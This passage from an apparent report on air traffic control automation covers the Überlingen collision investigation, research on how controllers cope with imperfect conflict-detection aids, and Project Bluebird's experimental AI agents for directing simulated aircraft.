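Flow restrictions take time to reduce traffic because they can't hold aircraft that have already departed. In Britain the restrictions began two and a half hours after the failure, while the stored data was still usable. Airlines wanted an earlier warning, even if the fault turned out to be minor. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. One compromise would be to warn airlines when the backup fails and restrict traffic later, at a time set in advance based on how long the stored data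 remains reliable.

A failure can also affect forecasts long after service resumes. In the archives, radar gaps on 13 November could look like empty sectors, and cancelled departures could look like low demand. Engineers therefore need to mark that day's records before training a model on them, or the model may learn to predict little traffic on a busy Friday afternoon.

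## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a missing warning and contradictory instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. The sky was clear at that height, neither aircraft had a relevant technical fault, and the Zurich controller responsible for them was handling only three aircraft. Conflict alert systems at two control centres and the TCAS units on both aircraft detected the danger before the collision.

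*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the events of the night from flight recorders, radar data and interviews with the controller. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

### One controller at two workstations

Zurich had two controllers on duty, but one went to rest at about 21:15, after traffic had thinned out. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller planned the traffic, issued the instructions and took over some of the supervisor's duties. The assistant who stayed with him was not qualified to control aircraft.

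When the controller's colleague left, neither of them knew that a delayed Airbus would be landing at Friedrichshafen, a nearby regional airport. To handle it, the controller rolled his chair between his workstation and the one next to it, which had a different radio frequency and a radar picture at a different scale. Crews on one frequency couldn't hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time.

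The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. When the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich 21 seconds later, their aircraft was at the same height, about 64 nautical miles away and on a crossing path. The controller didn't notice the conflict. Over the next few minutes he concentrated on the Airbus and tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about it, without getting through. BFU calculates that he had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the two aircraft were to stay properly separated, but he gave the instruction a minute after that.

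### What the maintenance had switched off

Technicians were changing how Zurich divided its upper airspace into sectors, and had put the radar display into a degraded mode to do so. The screens no longer matched aircraft with their flight plans automatically, and the visual conflict alert was unavailable. The minimum horizontal separation rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles. At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup phone system then developed a fault.

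The controller remembered the larger separation minimum but didn't realise that the visual alert was missing, and nothing on his screen indicated it. A memo issued the week before said that controllers would be working in the degraded mode, but it didn't explain what this meant for the alert or mention the phones. Neither controller had read the written instructions, which in any case left out the information they most needed.

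A system manager and a technical expert were in the control room and could have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there. The company's risk managers hadn't heard about the work, so they hadn't assessed it.

### The last two minutes

| Time | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic, 9.9 nautical miles away |
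| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS issues a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing, 7.1 miles apart |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds once in Zurich |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues an advisory to the Boeing to descend faster |
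| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues an advisory to the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both still descending |

The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing's lights 56 seconds before the collision. But at night and at that height, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's altitude or path by eye until the last few seconds.

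### The warnings that were produced, and why they failed

Zurich's visual alert normally appeared 120 seconds before two aircraft were due to come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. These two were closing at about 710 knots, so they would cover the last 6.5 nautical miles in 33 seconds. The alert would have appeared about 153 seconds before the collision, at roughly 21:33:00. The controller would then have had nearly 50 seconds to issue a routine instruction and keep full separation.

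The maintenance had cut only the link between the computer that generated the alert and the controllers' screens. The computer was still running, so it had presumably detected the conflict on time.

The audible alert had its own connection to a loudspeaker and still worked. It was designed to sound later, once the aircraft were within 6.5 miles of each other, and it sounded only once. It went to the right-hand workstation while the controller was speaking to the Tupolev from the left-hand one. Nobody in the room heard it, although tests afterwards found no fault.

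Hearing the warning would probably have made no difference. It would have drawn the controller's attention to a conflict he had started to resolve 11 seconds earlier, without revealing that the Boeing was descending too. Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within normal tolerance. The descent became clear at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

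Karlsruhe's alert worked, and controllers there tried to phone Zurich 11 times, starting at 21:33:36. If the first call had gone through, the Zurich controller would have had almost two minutes to prevent the collision. The main lines were working again at 21:34:37, but nobody told him, and he didn't answer the last few calls. The BFU thinks he probably ignored the ringing because he thought the phones were still out of service. He also didn't know that his own alert was unavailable.

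It is less certain that the controller was relying on the alert. He believed he could handle three aircraft, and the BFU insists that controllers must be able to keep traffic separated without it. But the BFU accepts that a controller who knew the alert was missing might have worked more cautiously or asked his colleague to stay.

### Two plans that would each have worked

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve full separation, but it would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued advisories. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the impact, so the Boeing would have passed that far above it by staying level. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the first TCAS advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev descended on the controller's instruction while the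 Boeing descended on its TCAS advisory.

TCAS units on two aircraft exchange data so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. The units had no information about the controller's instruction and didn't send their advisories to the ground, so the controller could learn of an advisory only from a crew's radio report. The Boeing's crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, because the copilot had been away from his seat and the frequency was then busy. A call from the Airbus partly drowned out the report.

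According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL manager Martin Griffin similarly said that many of the problems between the controllers' conflict alert and the onboard system arose because the two were developed separately.

The Tupolev crew were starting to descend on the controller's instruction when the climb advisory sounded. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion and seemed to confirm the decision to descend. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The copilot objected again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody took up his point. BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

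The Tupolev crew's rules didn't settle whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The flight manual called obeying controllers one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, left pilots free to use their own judgement. The Tupolev crew had studied TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised with it, but not with an advisory that contradicted a controller.

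### What changed, and how far it helps

The clearest change was to the rule on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey a TCAS advisory regardless of any contrary instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO now agrees that the advisory comes first, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, an article on a pilot's website. If the Tupolev's crew had followed this rule, the aircraft would have passed safely. But the rule doesn't make the advisory visible to the controller, so he can still contradict it. The rule makes such a contradiction less dangerous, provided that crews have practised ignoring urgent radio instructions that conflict with TCAS.

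Better reversal logic helps when one crew does not follow its advisory. The TCAS version on both aircraft could already reverse its advisories, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent needless reversals. One condition required the height difference in the new direction to exceed 100 feet. Both aircraft were descending at similar rates, and the BFU concluded that the conditions were not met. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with a modification that engineers had proposed before the accident, TCAS issued a reversal that would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had responded. After the reversal, the Tupolev's advisory would have matched the controller's instruction.

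TCAS version 7.1, which the European Union has required on large aircraft since December 2015, includes revised reversal logic. If one crew disobeys its instruction, the system can reverse the other crew's instruction without information about why the first crew disobeyed. This works only if the other crew still has time to change direction and does so.

Sending advisories to controllers automatically would address the lack of information more directly, and BFU asked ICAO to develop this. It could not have prevented the first instruction at Überlingen, which began seven seconds before the advisory. To prevent the second, the advisory would have had to reach the controller within seven seconds, less time than his radar picture took to update.

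For the missing alert, BFU recommended that workstations clearly indicate when the conflict alert is unavailable, and that an audible alert continue until the controller acknowledges it. It also recommended that incoming calls switch automatically to the backup phones. The indication is the most direct remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a memo or remembering a briefing. The alert also has to reach the right person. SUST, the Swiss accident investigation board, describes another incident in which a conflict alert appeared at two positions but not at the one where an instructor was directing one of the aircraft. The remedy was to show visual alerts on all the relevant approach screens, and it is listed as partially implemented.

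BFU's broader recommendations called for at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with a third when Zurich also handled approaches to Friedrichshafen. BFU also wanted maintenance procedures to state how each job would affect controllers' equipment and to plan extra staff for it. Skyguide, which ran the Zurich centre, accepted that its controller training and safety management had not been working properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

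A second controller would probably have spotted the conflict, because comparing planned routes with the radar picture was a separate job that nobody had time to do that night. But a second controller might not have known that the alert would disappear, since neither of the two on duty did.

### What carries over to learned models

The alert and TCAS both followed rules that engineers had written. A learned conflict detector could also stop working without the controller noticing, and the same kind of indicator would help. But distribution shift could make the detector's predictions worse while it kept running. If it found 95 of every 100 conflicts in normal conditions but only 70 in unfamiliar ones, an indicator that shows only whether the software is on would not change.

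Learned tools could also give contradictory instructions, and better accuracy wouldn't prevent this. Two models could each find a safe solution to the same conflict, but the two solutions could be incompatible. TCAS units avoid this between aircraft by exchanging their chosen directions. Learned tools would need a similar exchange that also included the instructions controllers give by voice.

The rule that TCAS comes first doesn't easily extend to machine-learning forecasts. The BFU justifies the rule by arguing that pilots have no better basis for a decision in the last seconds before a possible collision, and that the other crew will be receiving a matching advisory. Neither reason automatically applies to a model that recommends a turn ten minutes before a conflict. The controller has time to check the recommendation and may have information that the model lacks.

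TCAS's designers assumed that a crew would start to respond within five seconds. Because this assumption is explicit, engineers can test what happens when a crew does the opposite of what TCAS instructs. A model trained on past encounters, in which most crews complied, could depend on a similar assumption that nobody had written down. The recorded data would contain few cases like the Tupolev's, so engineers would have to simulate them.

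Repairing a learned model would be harder too. After the collision, EUROCONTROL ran the recorded data through the TCAS logic, confirmed that the logic had worked as designed, and tested a specific change. Investigators could rerun a learned model in the same way if someone had kept the exact version and its inputs, but they might find nothing as clear as the 100-foot condition to explain its output. Retraining the model to handle one encounter could also change its advice in others.

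## How controllers perform when conflict predictions are sometimes wrong

The Zurich controller handling the aircraft that collided over Überlingen got no visual alert because the system was disconnected for maintenance. A working conflict aid can also fail to warn a controller if it misses a conflict, and it can distract the controller with warnings about aircraft that would have passed safely. Researchers have tested how controllers cope with both kinds of error, mostly using aids built on hand-written rules. Far fewer experiments have used machine learning, and most of those measured whether controllers liked the advice, not whether they noticed when it was wrong.

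### Experiments with qualified controllers

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in two simulations of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. When an aid that predicted conflicts was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In the second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers using it were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers without it.

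An imperfect aid can still do more good than harm overall if it detects enough conflicts. Suppose controllers without an aid spot 95 out of 100 conflicts in time. With an aid, they deal with every conflict it detects but spot only half of those it misses. If the aid detects 98, they deal with 99 in total, more than they would alone. If it detects 85, they deal with only 92 or 93. In this example, the aid improves on controllers working alone only if it detects more than 90% of conflicts.

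Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid. Their performance fell significantly with an imperfect aid, and they felt more confident about working without it. They did slightly worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alerts, but the difference was only marginally significant.

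A later experiment by the same two researchers (2010) supports that tendency. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments, including this one, in *Separation Management*, a study for the FAA. They expressed the effect of each aid in standard deviations of performance, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and a negative number means that people did better without the aid. The table shows the controllers' results beside those of students in a flight simulation by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. The students have two figures for each aid because their experiment used two measures.

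| Participants | Events the aid detected | Alerts that were true | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers, 2010 | 67% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Certified controllers, 2010 | 100% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Students, 2007 | 20% | 100% | −1.01 and 0.37 |
| Students, 2007 | 100% | 56% | −2.23 and −2.37 |

An aid that missed a third of the conflicts gave controllers almost no benefit, while one that detected them all but gave some false alerts still helped. The two aids also differed in overall reliability, at 67% and 75%, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. The students, by contrast, suffered more from false alerts. Their aid was less reliable and supported a secondary task, so each false alert presumably pulled them away from their primary task.

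Across all 12 experiments, aids started to improve performance when they were right about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 72%, and only the 2010 experiment studied air traffic control. Most participants were not experts in their task. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already perform well without help, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might worsen their performance.

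### Why most alerts can be false even when the aid is accurate

Suppose 1 pair of aircraft in 1,000 is truly in conflict. An aid detects 99% of conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. Among 100,000 pairs there are 100 conflicts, of which the aid detects 99. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs. The share of its alerts that are true is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The aid classifies 99% of aircraft pairs correctly, but 10 of every 11 alerts are false. An aid that never gave an alert would classify 99.9% of the pairs correctly.

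The FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead, has the same problem. FAA engineers tested it on recorded Washington traffic, shifting some flights in time to create conflicts. The traffic included about 17,000 encounters, in which two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. About 10% of the probe's alerts were true with its existing settings, compared with 20% for the best of 30 experimental versions. The probe typically detected over 90% of conflicts in good time, and the best version wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the other encounters.

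The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how analysts score those results. If they count every safe pair that it didn't flag as a correct answer, it was right 96% of the time at best. If they don't count those pairs, the figure is 19%. Analysts therefore can't use the 65% threshold to decide whether the probe is good enough. Many of the safe pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, so not flagging them doesn't show that the probe works well. But some false alerts are useful. A controller may well want to know about two aircraft that will pass 5.2 miles apart when the minimum is 5.

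Designers can reduce false alerts by making the aid less sensitive, but it will then miss more conflicts. The table shows this trade-off for the same 100,000 pairs. It assumes the aid gives each pair a risk score and that the scores of safe and conflicting pairs follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Only the score that triggers an alert changes from row to row.

| Conflicts detected, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
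|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | about 5,900 | 1.7% |
| 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 95 | about 130 | 42% |

If a controller needs ten seconds to dismiss a false alert, dismissing them all takes about 2 hours 50 minutes at the middle setting and about 22 minutes at the bottom one. The middle setting detects four more conflicts, which seems worth the extra two and a half hours, provided controllers still respond to alerts after so many false ones. Better data, such as the route each crew intends to fly, would separate the two groups of scores more clearly and so reduce both kinds of error at once.

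### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

High rates of false alerts are normal in real control centres. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres, and 44% in units handling aircraft near airports, were nuisances. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be hard to tell from a nuisance.

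People in other jobs start to ignore alarms that are often false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in radar tracks around 495 real-world conflict alerts. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts didn't respond to more of their alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five centres and also found no association between false alerts and losses of separation.

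This is the strongest field evidence on the effects of imperfect conflict aids, because it concerns working controllers and real traffic, but it can't rule out a small effect. About 270 of the alerts were true, so if false alerts had doubled the share of true alerts that went unanswered from 1% to 2%, only about three more would have gone unanswered.

The result also may not hold where nearly every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months in upper airspace over West Africa, and experts judged 313 of them false. A controller there would see a true alert about once every five months. Roughly half the alerts the American controllers saw were true, so they had good reason to check each one.

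*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes an FAA simulation with eight controllers that ended up testing a poor conflict probe, because technical problems kept the probe's reliability low in more sessions than planned. Controllers still used the probe when it appeared on the main radar display, and it improved their performance, but they ignored it when it appeared only on the assistant's display. The large number of yellow alerts annoyed and distracted them. The study had too few participants to establish how reliable the probe has to be, but it suggests that controllers can get some benefit from an aid that is often wrong if they can see it without looking away from the traffic.

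### Noticing a conflict that the aid has missed

When the aid misses a conflict, nothing on the screen prompts the controller to look, whereas a false alert gives them something to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automation for their attention. People need not be lazy or careless to become complacent. Checking the aid less often is a sensible way to divide attention while the aid is working, and the harm appears only when it first fails.

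Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, which is responding to alerts, from reliance, which is trusting the aid when it gives no alert. In the study of 495 alerts, controllers showed less compliance but more reliance when the conflict was difficult to visualise, so they depended more on the system when they were less able to find the conflict themselves.

Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment fits this explanation and is the best evidence that qualified controllers are affected. The 2010 results also fit the explanation, since an aid that missed conflicts helped so little. All of this evidence comes from simulations, in which conflicts and failures are far more common than in real work. Controllers who encounter a missed conflict once in several months might be less watchful than those who encounter one in an afternoon.

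Distribution shift makes a machine-learning aid's reliability harder for controllers to judge. A controller who has checked the aid for weeks on ordinary days and found nothing wrong has learned very little about how it performs in unfamiliar traffic or weather.

### Following a wrong recommendation

An aid that recommends a solution can cause a different mistake, in which the controller follows wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish this from a missed warning in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Many other writers use "automation bias" for both.

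The clearest way to measure how often wrong advice misleads people is to record their own judgement before they see the advice. Otherwise, the advice might be blamed for errors they would have made without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, counts the cases where a doctor's initial judgement was correct but became wrong after the system's advice. This measure comes from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues.

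Most of the evidence comes from outside air traffic control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The participants may have had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

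This suggests that controllers would follow bad advice less often than those labellers did, but it doesn't show how often. Some experiments have found that controllers also reject good advice. In the European MUFASA project, researchers showed 16 controllers their own earlier solutions, disguised as the computer's advice. Controllers accepted these more often than other solutions, but sometimes rejected them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn then tested three possible reasons with 14 controllers. The controllers might solve the same conflict differently on different days, distrust a solution because it came from a machine, or dislike how the screen presented it. If inconsistency is the main reason, a controller may reject a recommendation without finding anything wrong with it.

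### Losing awareness and losing skill

When an aid fails completely, the controller has to take over at once. In an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with one of four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used more of it were worse at detecting collisions.

The participants were newly trained on a simple simulator, so the result is weak evidence about professional controllers. It also concerns awareness, which is what a person knows about the traffic at a given moment. A controller can lose awareness in a few minutes and regain it by studying the screen, but may not have time to do that in a busy sector.

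Skill fades over months or years and takes much longer to recover. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that loss. A proper test would follow controllers for at least a year after they start using a tool, and regularly have them work without it in a simulator. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), which draws on research with controllers, recommends protecting their expertise when new systems are introduced. That seems wise, but it is based on a plausible risk, not a measured decline in skill.

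Handing some flights entirely to automation could preserve controllers' skill, because they would still solve conflicts among the remaining flights every day. But an automated flight can come into conflict with one that the controller is handling, and someone then has to decide which of them moves.

### Showing uncertainty and explaining the advice

If only 9% of alerts are true, an aid could help by showing which alerts are more likely to be true, as Nöhren's colour-coded conflict detector does.

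Evidence that such displays improve decisions is mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, which reviews work in other fields, cites one experiment in which people trusted the system less when shown that its input data were very uncertain. Lower trust helps only if people lose trust in the predictions that are wrong. The review also cites an experiment in which showing the model's confidence as a percentage hardly changed how much people relied on it once they also knew its overall accuracy.

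The FAA's probe gives a red alert when the predicted paths of two aircraft come too close, and a yellow one when only the safety margins around those paths do, so a yellow alert roughly means a less certain conflict. The eight controllers who used it found the many yellow alerts a nuisance but still wanted some information about near conflicts. Willems and colleagues expected that a display with only red alerts would probably work better, and suggested further research on showing a limited number of near conflicts.

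Explanations are popular with designers, but experiments have rarely tested whether they help people catch mistakes. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a conflict-solving tool, one that explained its advice with a heat map and one that gave no explanation. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. With the heat map, brain recordings indicated a lower workload, and both groups were more willing to use the tool. The tool wasn't a learned model; it used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate routes and keeps mostly the best. The study's hypotheses covered workload, acceptance and willingness to use the tool, but not whether people detected bad advice.

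Greater acceptance could even make matters worse. Suppose 98 out of 100 recommendations are right, and controllers accept 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If an explanation raises these rates to 98% and 60%, controllers reject about two good recommendations instead of ten, but they also accept more wrong ones, 1.2 per 100 instead of 0.8. Researchers who measured only overall acceptance would count this as a success.

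In one encouraging example, an explanation exposed a mistake. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents manage a simulated sector and commented aloud on displays showing which aircraft the agents treated as relevant. One agent treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by a mile every five minutes, and concluded that the agent was too cautious. However, these controllers were there to comment and had no traffic of their own to manage. Overlooking excessive caution is also less dangerous than overlooking a missed conflict.

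### Matching the controller's own style

The most detailed experiment with machine-learning advice comes from MAHALO, a European research project. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe it in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine tasks and recommended a turn whenever it found a conflict.

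The system gave three kinds of recommendation. One matched the controller's own habits, another matched the group's, and the third came from a model that learned by trial and error to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible, without using the controllers' solutions. The team also varied how much the display explained. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading, the next added a diagram of headings that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also gave a written reason with the planned distance between the aircraft. Each controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

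Matching the advice to controllers' habits changed how often they accepted it, how much they agreed with it and how similar they thought it was to their own solution. The planned distance between aircraft mattered most for advice that ignored their habits. A controller who likes to leave 8 miles may reject a turn that leaves 5.5, even though both are legal. The level of explanation had no overall effect.

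The researchers had hoped to train a separate model for each controller, but 36 conflicts were too few for stable results, so they built the personal advice by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. A control centre would have far more data on each controller, but its traffic would also vary far more than in the study's two scenarios.

None of the nine conditions used deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether matching makes errors easier or harder to notice. If recommendations normally look like the controller's own solutions, an odd one may stand out. But a model trained to copy a controller may also copy that controller's mistakes, which the same controller is the least likely to notice.

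### Asking for a judgement first and practising failures

Another possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task with two samples, one from the US Military Academy at West Point and one from the general public. People switched from a different answer to the wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but the study used this order to measure automation bias, not to reduce it. Showing that the order helps would require a comparison group that saw the advice first.

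The method could suit a conflict probe that looks 20 minutes ahead. The software could wait briefly before showing a solution, to give the controller a chance to think of one. With a two-minute alert, any such delay would use up time needed to separate the aircraft. In the study of 495 alerts, controllers often acted before the alert, so they had made their own judgement first without being asked.

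Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. More hours with an aid that works may strengthen the habit of not checking it. Practice with failures is more promising, especially if it teaches controllers when the aid is likely to fail. Rein and colleagues expected such training to help, and the 2026 study of trust recommends teaching controllers the strengths and limits of AI agents, but neither measured the effect. A useful trial would train one of two groups of controllers on the aid's specific weak points, such as climbing aircraft, and then give both groups an unannounced failure several months later.

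### What makes a person's approval a real check

If a controller needs 20 seconds to check each recommendation properly and two arrive per minute on average, checking alone takes up two-thirds of the controller's time. By the queueing formula used earlier for aircraft delays, each recommendation then waits an average of 40 seconds before the controller starts checking it. At 2.7 recommendations per minute, the average wait is three minutes, which is longer than the horizon of a short-term conflict alert. The controller would have to check less carefully or leave some recommendations unchecked. It is unclear whether time pressure by itself increases automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting results from earlier research.

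Controllers also need information that doesn't depend on the aid. An explanation based on a false position will look just as convincing as one based on a true one, because the reasoning is correct and only the data are wrong. A separate radar measurement would expose the error, as would information the controller has but the software lacks, such as a pilot's radio request to turn away from a storm.

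To have authority over automated advice, controllers must be able to refuse it without much effort or fear of blame. In the Italian half of the MAHALO experiment, controllers could change the recommended turn or replace it with a climb or descent, but couldn't reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead. The team added a reject button for the Swedish half. In the labelling experiment, people let more errors through when correcting them took extra work. Controllers would probably also let more errors through if accepting advice took one click and refusing it took five.

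Managers can test whether approval works by planting wrong recommendations in simulator sessions and counting how many the controllers catch. If a group caught all 29 of 29 planted errors, managers could be 95% confident that its catch rate was above 90%, by the arithmetic applied earlier to SMART's reroutes. But 29 errors in a few sessions would put controllers on guard, so it would be more realistic to spread them over many controllers and ordinary training days, with perhaps one error each.

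### How far the findings apply to traffic managers

None of these experiments tested traffic managers, who usually have minutes or hours to question a forecast and can consult colleagues. Complacency caused by competing tasks should therefore be less of a problem for them. Overloads are also much more common than conflicts, so a larger share of overload warnings can be true, as most of AeroSense's were in the upper zone. That would give managers less reason to ignore them.

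Following bad advice may be a greater risk for managers than for controllers. The 2025 survey noted that many studies that found automation bias involved predicting future events, which are harder to judge than present ones. A controller can watch two aircraft converge, but a manager can't see traffic that is still hours away. Managers also get poor feedback, because acting on a correct forecast of congestion can prevent the congestion and make the forecast look wrong.

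Managers at San Francisco seldom acted on even very confident forecasts, while managers in Atlanta accepted most of SMART's recommendations on the one day with published figures. Neither record shows how well the managers could tell good advice from bad. To find out, the FAA would need to know how the rejected recommendations would have turned out, or test managers on replays of past days in which some of the forecasts are known to be wrong.

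## AI that proposes or issues instructions to aircraft: Project Bluebird

The planning tools described so far forecast traffic or suggest changes to it, and people decide what to do. Project Bluebird, a British research programme, is developing programs, which it calls agents, that make a controller's decisions by choosing the headings, heights and speeds pilots should fly. Its partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In the published trials, agents have instructed only simulated aircraft. Neither of the two agents with published exam results has passed the first simulator exam for trainee controllers.

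A false alert distracts a controller, but a wrong instruction can put two aircraft in conflict that would otherwise have passed safely. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that the tools controllers use today flag possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. They consider EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype the closest to automating that decision, but it relies on hand-written methods and was not yet in operation when they wrote. The Bluebird partners are aiming for full autonomy mainly to find out how far it is possible. The partners then plan to scale back to more realistic uses, such as advising controllers, according to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine Aerospace America.

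### A digital twin of the airspace

A digital twin is a software copy of a real system, built and updated with data from it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers the high-level airspace managed by NATS's London Area Control Centre. The twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, weather, controllers' instructions and radar positions about six seconds apart.

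Researchers choose one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded movements, and the twin starts to simulate each aircraft when that aircraft enters the agent's airspace. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft, so it has to cope with forecasting errors, as a human controller does.

Two aircraft of the same type may climb at different rates because of their weight, their airlines' procedures or their pilots' choices. EUROCONTROL's standard model, BADA, gives each type a single profile. It is based on an energy balance:

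(T − D) × V = m × g × (rate of climb) + m × V × (acceleration),

where T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The Bluebird team keeps this equation but replaces BADA's fixed profiles of speed, thrust and drag with profiles generated at random by a model trained on past flights. The model condenses each recorded profile into a few numbers, learns which combinations are common, and produces new ones. The energy balance keeps the results physically plausible.

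The team checked the model against real descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in this airspace, using flights it had held back from training. Simulated descent times would have to shift by an average of 32 seconds to match the distribution of real ones. The researchers also compared the model's most likely paths with traffic from one week in July 2019. The model's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA.

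That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum. The model also doesn't yet adjust its predictions to how a particular aircraft is flying that day. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to show that the twin is good enough for training and testing agents, but they don't yet claim to have shown it. Among other gaps, the twin can't simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed or faster as one to fly at exactly that speed.

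### Rules, optimisation and learning

By January 2026 the project had developed five mature agents. One of them, Hawk, follows a decision tree based on training materials and interviews with controllers. One set of its rules keeps aircraft separated, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising altitude sooner.

Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights. An optimisation algorithm looks for an efficient plan that keeps aircraft safe by trying many variations and concentrating on the better ones. Every aircraft must also leave the sector at the height agreed with the next sector.

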